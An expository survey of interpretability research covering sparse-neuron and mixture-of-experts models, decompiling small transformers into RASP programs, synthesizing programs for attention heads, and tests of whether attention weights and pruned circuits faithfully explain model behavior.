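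To test how readable a neuron is, a language model describes it from the passages that activate it most, then uses only that description to judge which of 20 new passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. The sparse model averaged 0.866 over 100 random neurons, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicts text equally well and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so width alone does not explain the gain. One neuron in the sparse model responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

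The price is width. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of *K*, and found that the loss roughly follows

$$L(M, K) = 1.696\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by the size of the residual stream. The ratio of the exponents is about 0.4, so reducing *K* by some factor requires increasing the width by that factor to the power of 0.4 to keep the loss the same. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore takes $8^{0.4}$, or about 2.3 times as many neurons.

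The main sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the fully dense model that matches its loss. The layer also has to compute all 8,192 activations before selecting the 8 largest, so inactive neurons still require computation. Very wide and sparse models also have more neurons that almost never activate. These made up 22.9% of neurons in the most extreme model, compared with 3.5% in the main one.

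Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of eleven neurons is enough to keep 95% of that probability when all the others are off. It includes neurons for the words "for", "something" and "to", one for a character's hunger, and several that promote verbs. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value makes "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Of 15 further prompts, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that met the same standard, and the median circuit had 12.

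These circuits consist only of MLP neurons, and the model uses ordinary softmax attention. The circuits show which concepts lead to the answer, but not how the attention heads combine those concepts. The method would therefore complement discrete attention, which simplifies the attention layers.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This supports superposition as an account of how a network represents many concepts when it has to use few neurons, at least in a small, deliberately compressed model.

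### How experts specialize

Mixture-of-experts models already make discrete choices on a large scale. They replace the MLP in a layer with many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert, and keeps the highest scores. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

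where *T* is the set of chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert *i* and $g_i$ is its weight, usually from a softmax. The router thus works much like top-*k* attention, with experts in place of tokens. The experts that it does not choose do not run for that token. Developers use this design because it lets a model have many more parameters without much more computation per token.

Expert routing may also make neurons easier to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared 12 models with and without experts on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they picked the most informative neurons in a layer or expert and trained a simple classifier on their activity. In models with experts, a classifier using one neuron was often almost as good as one using 64, but in dense models it often did poorly, which suggests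 that dense models spread the concept across many neurons.

The effect was stronger when the router picked a smaller share of the experts. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, had less readable neurons than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. If this pattern holds, the industry's move toward sparser routing is making models more readable as a side effect.

However, the comparison's design favors models with experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted them. They also kept the best result across all layers and experts, and a model with dozens of experts per layer has many more chances of a good result. The first problem affects the trend across models with experts less than it affects the comparison with dense models, but the second may still affect that trend because models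 with sparser routing also tend to have more experts to search.

Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. For each one, they collected the passages in which it made its largest contributions to the residual stream and had a language model write a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to tell 10 such passages from 10 in which other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another continues patent documents, and a third handles Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad fields such as biology.

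They also used the labels to write new test sentences. For the phrase "address the elephant in the room", they predicted that one expert would become active at "the" and promote "room". In most such tests, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, it was idle 80% of the time. Both results are weaker than they sound because the model uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token. Being in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert, and an expert picked at random would be idle 87.5% of the time.

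### Building experts for readability

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, changed the design itself. An expert in an ordinary model is still a dense MLP, so their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside each expert to silence most of its neurons. They also replaced the usual router with one that prefers the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number for expert *j* from the average and spread of its weights:

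$$\text{active neurons} \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

*D* is the number of neurons in the expert, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs for the current token, and Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed number lies below a given value.

The models were trained on records of chess games because the board position provides a known answer to compare the neurons with. The score in the table measures how well one can reconstruct the board from the neurons' activity. The models with experts have eight per layer and use two at a time. All models use the same number of parameters per token.

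| Model | Board reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| Dense | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.581 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.734 |
| Experts with the new router | 0.740 |
| Experts with ReLU | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.840 |

Most of the gain over ordinary experts comes from ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166, and the new router adds little. ReLU did not help the dense model, so it seems to work only in combination with experts. MoE-X predicted chess moves about as well as the other models, so making the model more readable barely reduced accuracy in this setting. On ordinary text, the smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for ordinary experts and 22.8 for a dense model with fewer active parameters.

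Monet, a model designed so that each expert represents one concept, scored at most 0.528 on this test, below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues conclude that the field needs to re-examine claims of readability.

### Why a router picks an expert

A router's choice is discrete, so anyone can see which experts ran, but the reasons for the choice can still be unclear. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that a typical expert handles several unrelated subjects. One expert they examined was active for C and C++ preprocessor directives and for herbs and spices. Another was active for medical conditions and electronic components.

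To measure this, they used sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal vectors into more readable features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predict whether the router will choose it, and grouped all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The actual average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, so experts are more coherent than random sets of features but far from having one subject each.

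Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. First, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, just as superposition allows rarely active concepts to share neurons. Second, training usually penalizes routers for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts to avoid this penalty.

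RouterInterp uses the features to write better explanations. For each expert, a language model summarizes examples of the 45 most predictive features, including both cases where the router chose the expert and cases where it did not. Lasy and colleagues then tested how well another language model could predict from the summary when the router would choose the expert.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
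|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8, but their test was easier than Lasy and colleagues' test. Half of their examples were positive, so a rule that always answers "yes" scores 0.67. In Lasy and colleagues' test, 15% were positive, and the same rule scores 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also used only passages in which the expert had an especially strong effect. An expert may do one recognizable thing in those passages and many other things elsewhere.

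The findings about neurons and routing are compatible because an expert can contain one neuron that responds only to preprocessor directives and another that responds only to herbs. Both neurons would be readable even though the expert as a whole is not. Expert routing therefore has the same limitation as a hard attention head, whose attention map shows which token was selected but not why.

Much smaller experts might avoid mixing meanings. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small model with 1,024 experts per layer, each equivalent to a single neuron. Based on the ten words each expert promotes most, about 15% of the experts were clear specialists, such as one for "before", "after" and "prior", while 65% still mixed meanings to a moderate degree. Interventions supported some of the labels. Blocking one geographic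 expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But blocking the experts labeled for numbers or for words like "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

### Are ordinary neurons readable enough already?

All of these designs assume that ordinary neurons are hard to read, which several groups disputed in 2026. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that networks are already clean. Part of the argument concerns the image model InceptionV1. Its last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons, which helped persuade the field that superposition was common. According to Cammarata, ordinary architectural improvements make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without a larger model or different data.

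*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, describes neurons in language models as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran their main test of sparsity on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. An ordinary model may therefore already come close to the activation sparsity that Korznikov and colleagues had to impose, although 320 neurons per layer is still 40 times as many as their model uses.

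Researchers have also found circuits made of ordinary neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. In a task where the model names the capital of the state containing a given city, they identified small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changed the answer by adjusting them. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represent related concepts.

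A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons in safety work. Neurons they selected by reading descriptions and examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering a model's behavior with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

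These results weaken the case for new architectures, especially ones that need far more computation. If people can read the neurons of the models that companies already use, 100 times the computation or eight times the width is hard to justify. But a model with readable neurons may still have too many of them to follow. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

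Korznikov and colleagues' dense models also scored only a little above chance on readability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most neurons have one main function. But their models are tiny, and neurons in larger models may have clearer functions. The methods also differ, since Korznikov and colleagues relied on automatic descriptions of what activates a neuron, Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately, and Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron contributes to the output. Nobody has yet settled the question by applying the same test to both kinds of model at a large scale.

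Making neurons readable would also not make the connections between them readable. In an ordinary MLP, each neuron takes input from every entry of the residual stream. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's dense models, at most 1.5% of the individual weights had a reliable short description. Sparse weights address this problem directly, but so far only in small models.

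## Recovering programs from transformers with ordinary attention

Discrete attention, sparse links and sparse weights all require a special model. The alternative is to train a standard transformer with softmax attention and then translate it into a program. Researchers have done this for small models that perform a single task. Their results suggest that legibility may depend more on what a model has learned than on its attention rule.

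### Short programs and long inputs

Before anyone could extract such programs, indirect evidence suggested that they might exist. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another, so that "2 5" should produce "2 3 4 5". After training on sequences of up to 50 tokens, it counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100. Transformers trained on parity or ordinary addition failed on inputs only slightly longer than those in training. The tasks on which transformers succeeded could be solved by short programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, and the others could not.

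Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program must describe the solution, and no shorter program may fit the training data but fail on longer inputs. A possible reason is that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data. For counting, that program adds 1 to the last number until it reaches the end, whatever the length. The conjecture is only about the model's behavior, not whether its trained weights resemble the program.

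A later version uses the counting language C-RASP and predicts that transformers generalize exactly when a C-RASP program exists. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), half of this prediction, that the transformer generalizes if a program exists, is a theorem under an idealized model of training.

Trained transformers do not generalize on parity for strings with at most 50 ones, even though C-RASP can express it by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on). In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the length of the program. The list grows with the maximum number of ones, *k*, and their bound on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with *k*. A program that checks for more than *k* ones needs to contain only one number, so its bound grows much more slowly, and transformers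 also generalized much better on this task. These are upper bounds, so parity might need an enormous training set, but the bounds do not prove that it does.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that, for C-RASP programs in general, no algorithm can learn the right program perfectly from examples, even when it knows the program's maximum size. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises the more basic doubt that a short program for a task may not be easy to learn, because large, randomly initialized transformers probably mix many computations chaotically.

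### Rewriting the weights

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) test whether trained models contain such programs. They do the reverse of compilers such as Tracr, translating a trained transformer into D-RASP, a version of RASP that keeps softmax. Under some restrictions, including rounded values and no position information, D-RASP can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

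The translation keeps track of where each part of a vector came from. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position *i* is

$$x_i = E\,t_i + P\,p_i$$

where $t_i$ is a list with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and $p_i$ does the same for the position. The matrices *E* and *P* turn these lists into dense vectors. If *Q* and *K* are a head's query and key matrices, its score splits into four parts:

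$$x_i^\top Q^\top K x_j = t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j$$

Each expression in brackets is a table. The first has a row for every possible query token and a column for every possible key token, so one entry might show that the token 14 attends strongly to the token 15. The model's hidden dimensions no longer appear.

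The program makes what a head copies readable in the same way, by averaging the lists of 0s and 1s instead of dense values. A head that puts 70% of its weight on the letter a and 30% on b produces 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b, and a later table converts these numbers into effects on the output.

Layer normalization makes programs harder to recover because it divides each vector by a standard deviation that depends on all of the vector's components. Huang and colleagues replace this division with multiplication by a constant. If the replacement changes nothing, the program computes exactly the same function as the transformer. In practice, they train the constants to keep the outputs as close as possible to the original transformer's.

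The exact program is huge because it has a separate variable for every route that information can take. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a table for every pair of variables. With four layers, the program has 16,201,616 lines.

### Cutting the program down

Most of these lines have little effect on the output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues put a trainable gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant. Training penalizes open gates and any change in the model's output probabilities. They first train gates on connections between whole heads and MLPs, then on individual routes and tables, so they never have to write out the full program.

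They then try to replace each remaining table or MLP with a named primitive, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". For a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the result is

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets mean the head averages all tokens equally, so `a1` holds each letter's share of the input. The second line uses these shares as scores, so the most common letter scores highest. The 16,201,616-line program shrank to these three lines, as did a 56-line program from a one-layer model.

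### Copying a list

Another model copies a list of numbers in which no number repeats. Leaving out the special rules for markers, its program is

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
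```

The first two lines record the previous token at each position:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

At the separator, a special rule fetches the first number, 14. The model outputs it, then finds a position where `a1` is 14, which is the second column, and copies 23. In the same way, 23 leads to 6, and 6 leads to 9. No number follows 9 in the list, so the bias produces the end marker.

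This is the induction circuit again, but here an automatic procedure found it and wrote it as code. The code shows why the list must not contain repeats. In the list 14, 23, 14, 9, two positions have 14 as their previous token, so the head would split its weight equally between 23 and 9.

Both heads work almost like hard attention. The primitives multiply the scores by 10,000, so a matching token gets practically all the weight. Huang and colleagues report that the learned tables often contain large numbers too. Training can therefore produce near-hard lookups even when the model isn't constrained to use them.

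### Which models they could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They count decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of random inputs, the program's predictions match the model's at every position where the model was trained to make one.

| Tasks | Decompiled among those where a model generalized | Decompiled among the rest |
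|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

This is good evidence for the short-program conjecture, although three of the nine languages hardly test attention. For example, the program for strings of a's followed by b's, c's, d's and e's only needs to read the current letter.

The program for brackets nested up to four deep is more informative. Like the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse model, it averages over all tokens, but it also uses the start marker to measure length. After the marker and "(()", opening brackets make up 1/2 of the tokens, closing brackets 1/4 and the marker 1/4. The opening share exceeds the closing share by exactly the marker's share, so one bracket is open. This program avoids the errors that Gao and colleagues' circuit made by using proportions in place of counts.

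Layer normalization was the obstacle in all five languages where a model generalized but decompilation failed. One of these languages was brackets nested up to three deep, even though the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A failed decompilation therefore does not show that a model lacks a simple algorithm.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. All ten models trained to find the most frequent letter decompiled to the same program, although pruning had left seven different circuits. Across these runs, the link between generalization and successful decompilation was weaker. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, they decompiled two models even though none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. On a harder copying task, all ten generalized, but they could decompile only seven.

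### What a 90% match leaves out

Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. It is strict for long outputs. If errors are independent, matching 90% of 75-token outputs means disagreeing on only about one token in 700. However, they test random inputs, and the disagreements may all involve one rare kind of input.

A program can also be less accurate than its model. The sorting program sorts 90% of lists correctly, while the model sorts at least 97.8% correctly in every range of lengths. The program leaves out whatever accounts for the difference.

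Using named primitives can lower a program's agreement with the transformer. Average agreement stayed at 95%, but one program for interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80%, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%. The library of primitives covers 34% of the attention tables and 19% of the MLPs, and a person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps or sample inputs and outputs.

The number of lines can therefore be misleading. The sorting program has only five lines, but the first contains a table with more than 22,000 entries. The entries follow a clear pattern, though, in which each number attends most strongly to the next larger number in the list. An MLP then picks the number with the most weight.

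### The algorithm or the attention rule?

Softmax by itself does not make a model illegible, as two of the copying models show. Both copied lists perfectly at the lengths used in training, but only one could be decompiled. That model had two layers with one head each, and it was still right 99.1% of the time on the longest inputs. The other had four layers with four heads each, and it was never right on those inputs. The task and the attention rule were the same, so the difference must come from the solutions the models learned.

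Having to match erratic behavior on long inputs does not fully explain the second model's failure. Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor at longer ones, and tried to match each model only at the training lengths. This worked for three. The other three gave the right answers through computations that the method could not simplify.

The sorting task supports the same conclusion. Friedman and colleagues' discrete model produced about 300 lines of sorting code, much of it rules of thumb, while the soft model's program is a recognizable algorithm. But the soft model writes its answer one number at a time, so it only has to find the next larger number. Training discrete models on Huang and colleagues' own tasks would allow a fairer comparison, but they did not do this.

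Even a model that generalizes can become harder to read with more training. On the harder copying task, in which single numbers may repeat but pairs may not, an early version of one model used attention alone to match the last two tokens. After more training, the model was no more accurate, but it now used an MLP that combines three tokens at a time. Ordinary training therefore does not guarantee a simple program. A discrete model always yields a program, but that program may be too complicated to understand.

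### From single tasks to language models

Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data are too varied. They think such a model may contain small programs for particular tasks, as the induction heads in real language models suggest, but they have not tested this.

The method also faces practical obstacles. It assumes absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own vector. Most current models use rotary embeddings, under which a head's score table would differ for every distance between tokens. Large vocabularies also make the tables very large. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a single table of token pairs would have 2.5 billion entries.

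### Programs that imitate attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) applied a less exact method to real language models with up to 3 billion parameters. For each attention head, they gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the head's strongest attention weights on simple children's stories. Claude then wrote a Python function to predict the head's attention map from the text alone. This is easy for one GPT-2 head, in which nearly every token attends to itself. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150.

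To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compare its predicted weights $\hat A$ with the real weights *A*:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. A score of 70% means about 82% of the attention weight matches the program's prediction.

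With the best program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, but the paper's appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, so the exact scores are uncertain. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, scored much lower.

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Programs written for the head in question averaged only 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. Claude seems to have produced a useful collection of common patterns, such as attending to the first token, more than accurate descriptions of individual heads.

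Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' attention weights with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity on the children's stories by as little as 16% on average. By comparison, when Draye and colleagues closed more than 99% of GPT-2's attention links, its perplexity rose by about 2%, but they used different text and retrained the model to adapt.

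Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs that had the wrong kind of pattern raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, so the patterns matter. But many of the heads that fit best are attention sinks, which do little. In TinyLlama, switching off the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did less damage than switching heads off at every replacement level.

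On multiple-choice questions, Hayes and colleagues replaced 30–40% of the heads with programs without a significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what these heads do. That conclusion is too strong, because deleting the same heads from GPT-2 gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of them were gone.

The programs also describe only where a head attends. The original network still supplies the values the head copies and the MLPs that process them. Some of the code may not be fully legible, since Claude could use spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical parsers are trained neural networks. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) instead looks for rules that describe the features in attention layers' outputs, including skip-gram rules, which link words that need not be adjacent.

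## Testing whether a readable account is the true one

Researchers test whether a short program or small circuit faithfully describes a model by altering the model's internals, trying the account on new inputs, or checking whether the same method would also "explain" something that isn't there. Accounts that looked convincing have often failed these tests.

### Do attention weights explain predictions?

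The longest-running dispute is about attention weights. Many text classifiers of the 2010s used an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time, to produce a vector for each word, and then a single attention layer to take a weighted average of the vectors. Researchers often treated the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the model's decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They first compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changes the prediction. The weights often did not correlate with these measures. They then looked for very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, and found them easily.

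Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, one text at a time, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The classifier reduces each film review, which averages 179 words in their data, to a single number that many different sets of weights are bound to produce. Finding such weights does not show that any model would learn to use them.

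Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy an original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On four datasets, these models were as accurate as the original with substantially different attention. But the alternative attention weights were usually less informative. A simple network that sees each word in isolation classified film reviews with an F1 score of 0.905 using the original weights, 0.863 using equal weights, and 0.700 using the alternative weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but a model could make the same predictions with different weights.

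Another of their checks, simpler and worth running on any model, was to fix all the attention weights to be equal and retrain. On two news datasets, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. If a model performs almost as well without learned attention weights, those weights cannot explain much of its behavior. The programs that Hayes and colleagues wrote for GPT-2's heads have a similar problem, since deleting many of those heads barely affected accuracy.

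Attention maps can also look the same when a model succeeds and when it fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to say a particular word. When the model was strongly inclined to say it anyway, the forbidden word in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" got 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a few heads that made the difference.

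### Does sparser attention point to the right words?

One might hope that sparse attention would settle the matter, because it leaves fewer words to consider. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on two sentiment datasets and one topic dataset, using both LSTMs and transformers. They compared softmax with sparsemax and with a variant whose sparsity they could adjust. To measure the importance of word *i*, they used the gradient of the model's output *f* with respect to the word's initial vector $x_i$:

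$$g_i = \frac{\lVert \partial f / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial f / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

They then calculated the entropy of these scores, scaled from 0 to 1. In a text of 100 words, the entropy is 0 if one word has all the importance, 0.5 if ten words share it equally, and 1 if all 100 do.

The same measure shows how many words influence the vector at a single position, which is what the attention layer weights. For the LSTM with sparsemax on film reviews, the average was 0.72, which in a 179-word review is equivalent to about 42 words sharing the influence equally. We therefore learn little about word 7 from a weight of 1 on position 7. Attention matched the importance of these mixed vectors fairly well, but it matched the importance of the words themselves much less well.

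Making attention sparser did not help. The importance of the words remained widely spread, and on film reviews its correlation with the attention weights fell as sparsity rose. Meister and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to attend to fewer positions may move more information into those positions beforehand. Their measurements give this little support, since sparsemax left the vectors about as mixed as softmax did, or slightly less. They also state that importance became more spread out as attention became sparser, but their reported correlations have the opposite sign.

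*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) had reached a more favorable conclusion with a different test. An explainer picks a few words from a text, and a reader that sees only those words guesses what the classifier predicted. When the reader was a simple classifier, the words with the highest sparsemax weights led to the right guess for 93.3% of film reviews, compared with 93.1% for softmax and 86.3% for words chosen by gradients. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rates were 82.9% for sparsemax and 78.7% for softmax.

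This is weak evidence for sparse attention. The sparsemax and softmax scores come from different classifiers, and Treviso and Martins warn against comparing such scores. Sparsemax also had no advantage with human readers, scoring 89.0% against softmax's 89.3% on film reviews and 68.3% against 72.0% on the sentence task. In addition, the test measures whether the words convey the prediction, not whether the classifier relied on them. The best score with human readers on film reviews was 96.8%, from a separate explainer that Treviso and Martins trained together with a simulated reader and that used fewer than three words per review.

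Neither study contradicts the later findings that sparse models have smaller circuits. Meister and colleagues asked whether the weights in an attention layer identify the important input words. Their LSTMs mixed information from different words before the attention layer, so no attention rule could have prevented the mixing. Draye and colleagues found their circuits by intervening on the model's components, so a circuit can trace information through the layers even when it ends up far from the word it came from. How much such a circuit can be trusted still depends on the method used to extract it.

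### Circuits that compute something else

Gao and colleagues extracted circuits from their weight-sparse transformers by pruning nodes that seemed unnecessary for a task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated this with two-layer models trained on children's stories. The original finding mostly held up. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether these circuits described what the models do.

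Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. After "when rita went to the woods," the model should normally continue with "she", but Drori changed the target to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A model would not learn this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that follows it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to keep is evidently a form of training, and it can assemble a computation that the full model never performs.

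Pruning can also remove the attention pattern being explained. When the full model chooses between "he" and "she", one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, because pruning removed its queries and keys. The circuit still works because the head's remaining values are close to zero except at names. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the head computes an average, when in the full model it does something close to a lookup.

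Some nodes play different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node is negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another separates questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question.

The last test used a kind of prompt that was left out of pruning. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned only on prompts like this, with one male and one female name, so two rules fit equally well. A circuit could match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model is right on 81% of same-gender prompts, compared with 89% of the original kind, so it cannot be relying on the second rule. Drori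 pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they were using the second rule.

Layer normalization may be part of the reason. Because it rescales the final vector, a vector of length 5 that points 1 unit toward the right answer has the same effect as one of length 100 that points 20 units toward it. A circuit with a few minor nodes can then give an answer as decisive as the full model's. When Drori kept the rescaling factors from the full model, the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in another, so keeping the factors does not fully solve the problem.

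These results are evidence against the pruning method but, as Drori points out, not much evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. They may also exaggerate the problem in the original circuits, because Drori set pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but now thinks that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. One commenter, who had generally found that zeros gave larger circuits, was surprised by this. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit also correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes on unusual inputs, which is the kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed.

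Drori expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because the methods that simplify them do not directly minimize the loss on a task. Researchers can draw such graphs with auxiliary networks called cross-layer transcoders. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, reports that in a toy model whose computation was known, these transcoders replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps. Common penalties that favor sparse explanations encouraged this replacement. A comparable error in a language model would be a graph that leads straight from a city to the capital of its state when the model computes the state first.

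### Ways of deleting a component

All these tests use ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with something uninformative. The result can depend on how the replacement is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this on a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit's discoverers replaced everything outside it with average activity and found that it preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead of whole components, which fits the discoverers' hypothesis better, the typical score was well above 100%.

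A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and 0.3. Averaging the points first gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. On a few real prompts, the circuit's score was tens of thousands of percent. Such a circuit may be faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

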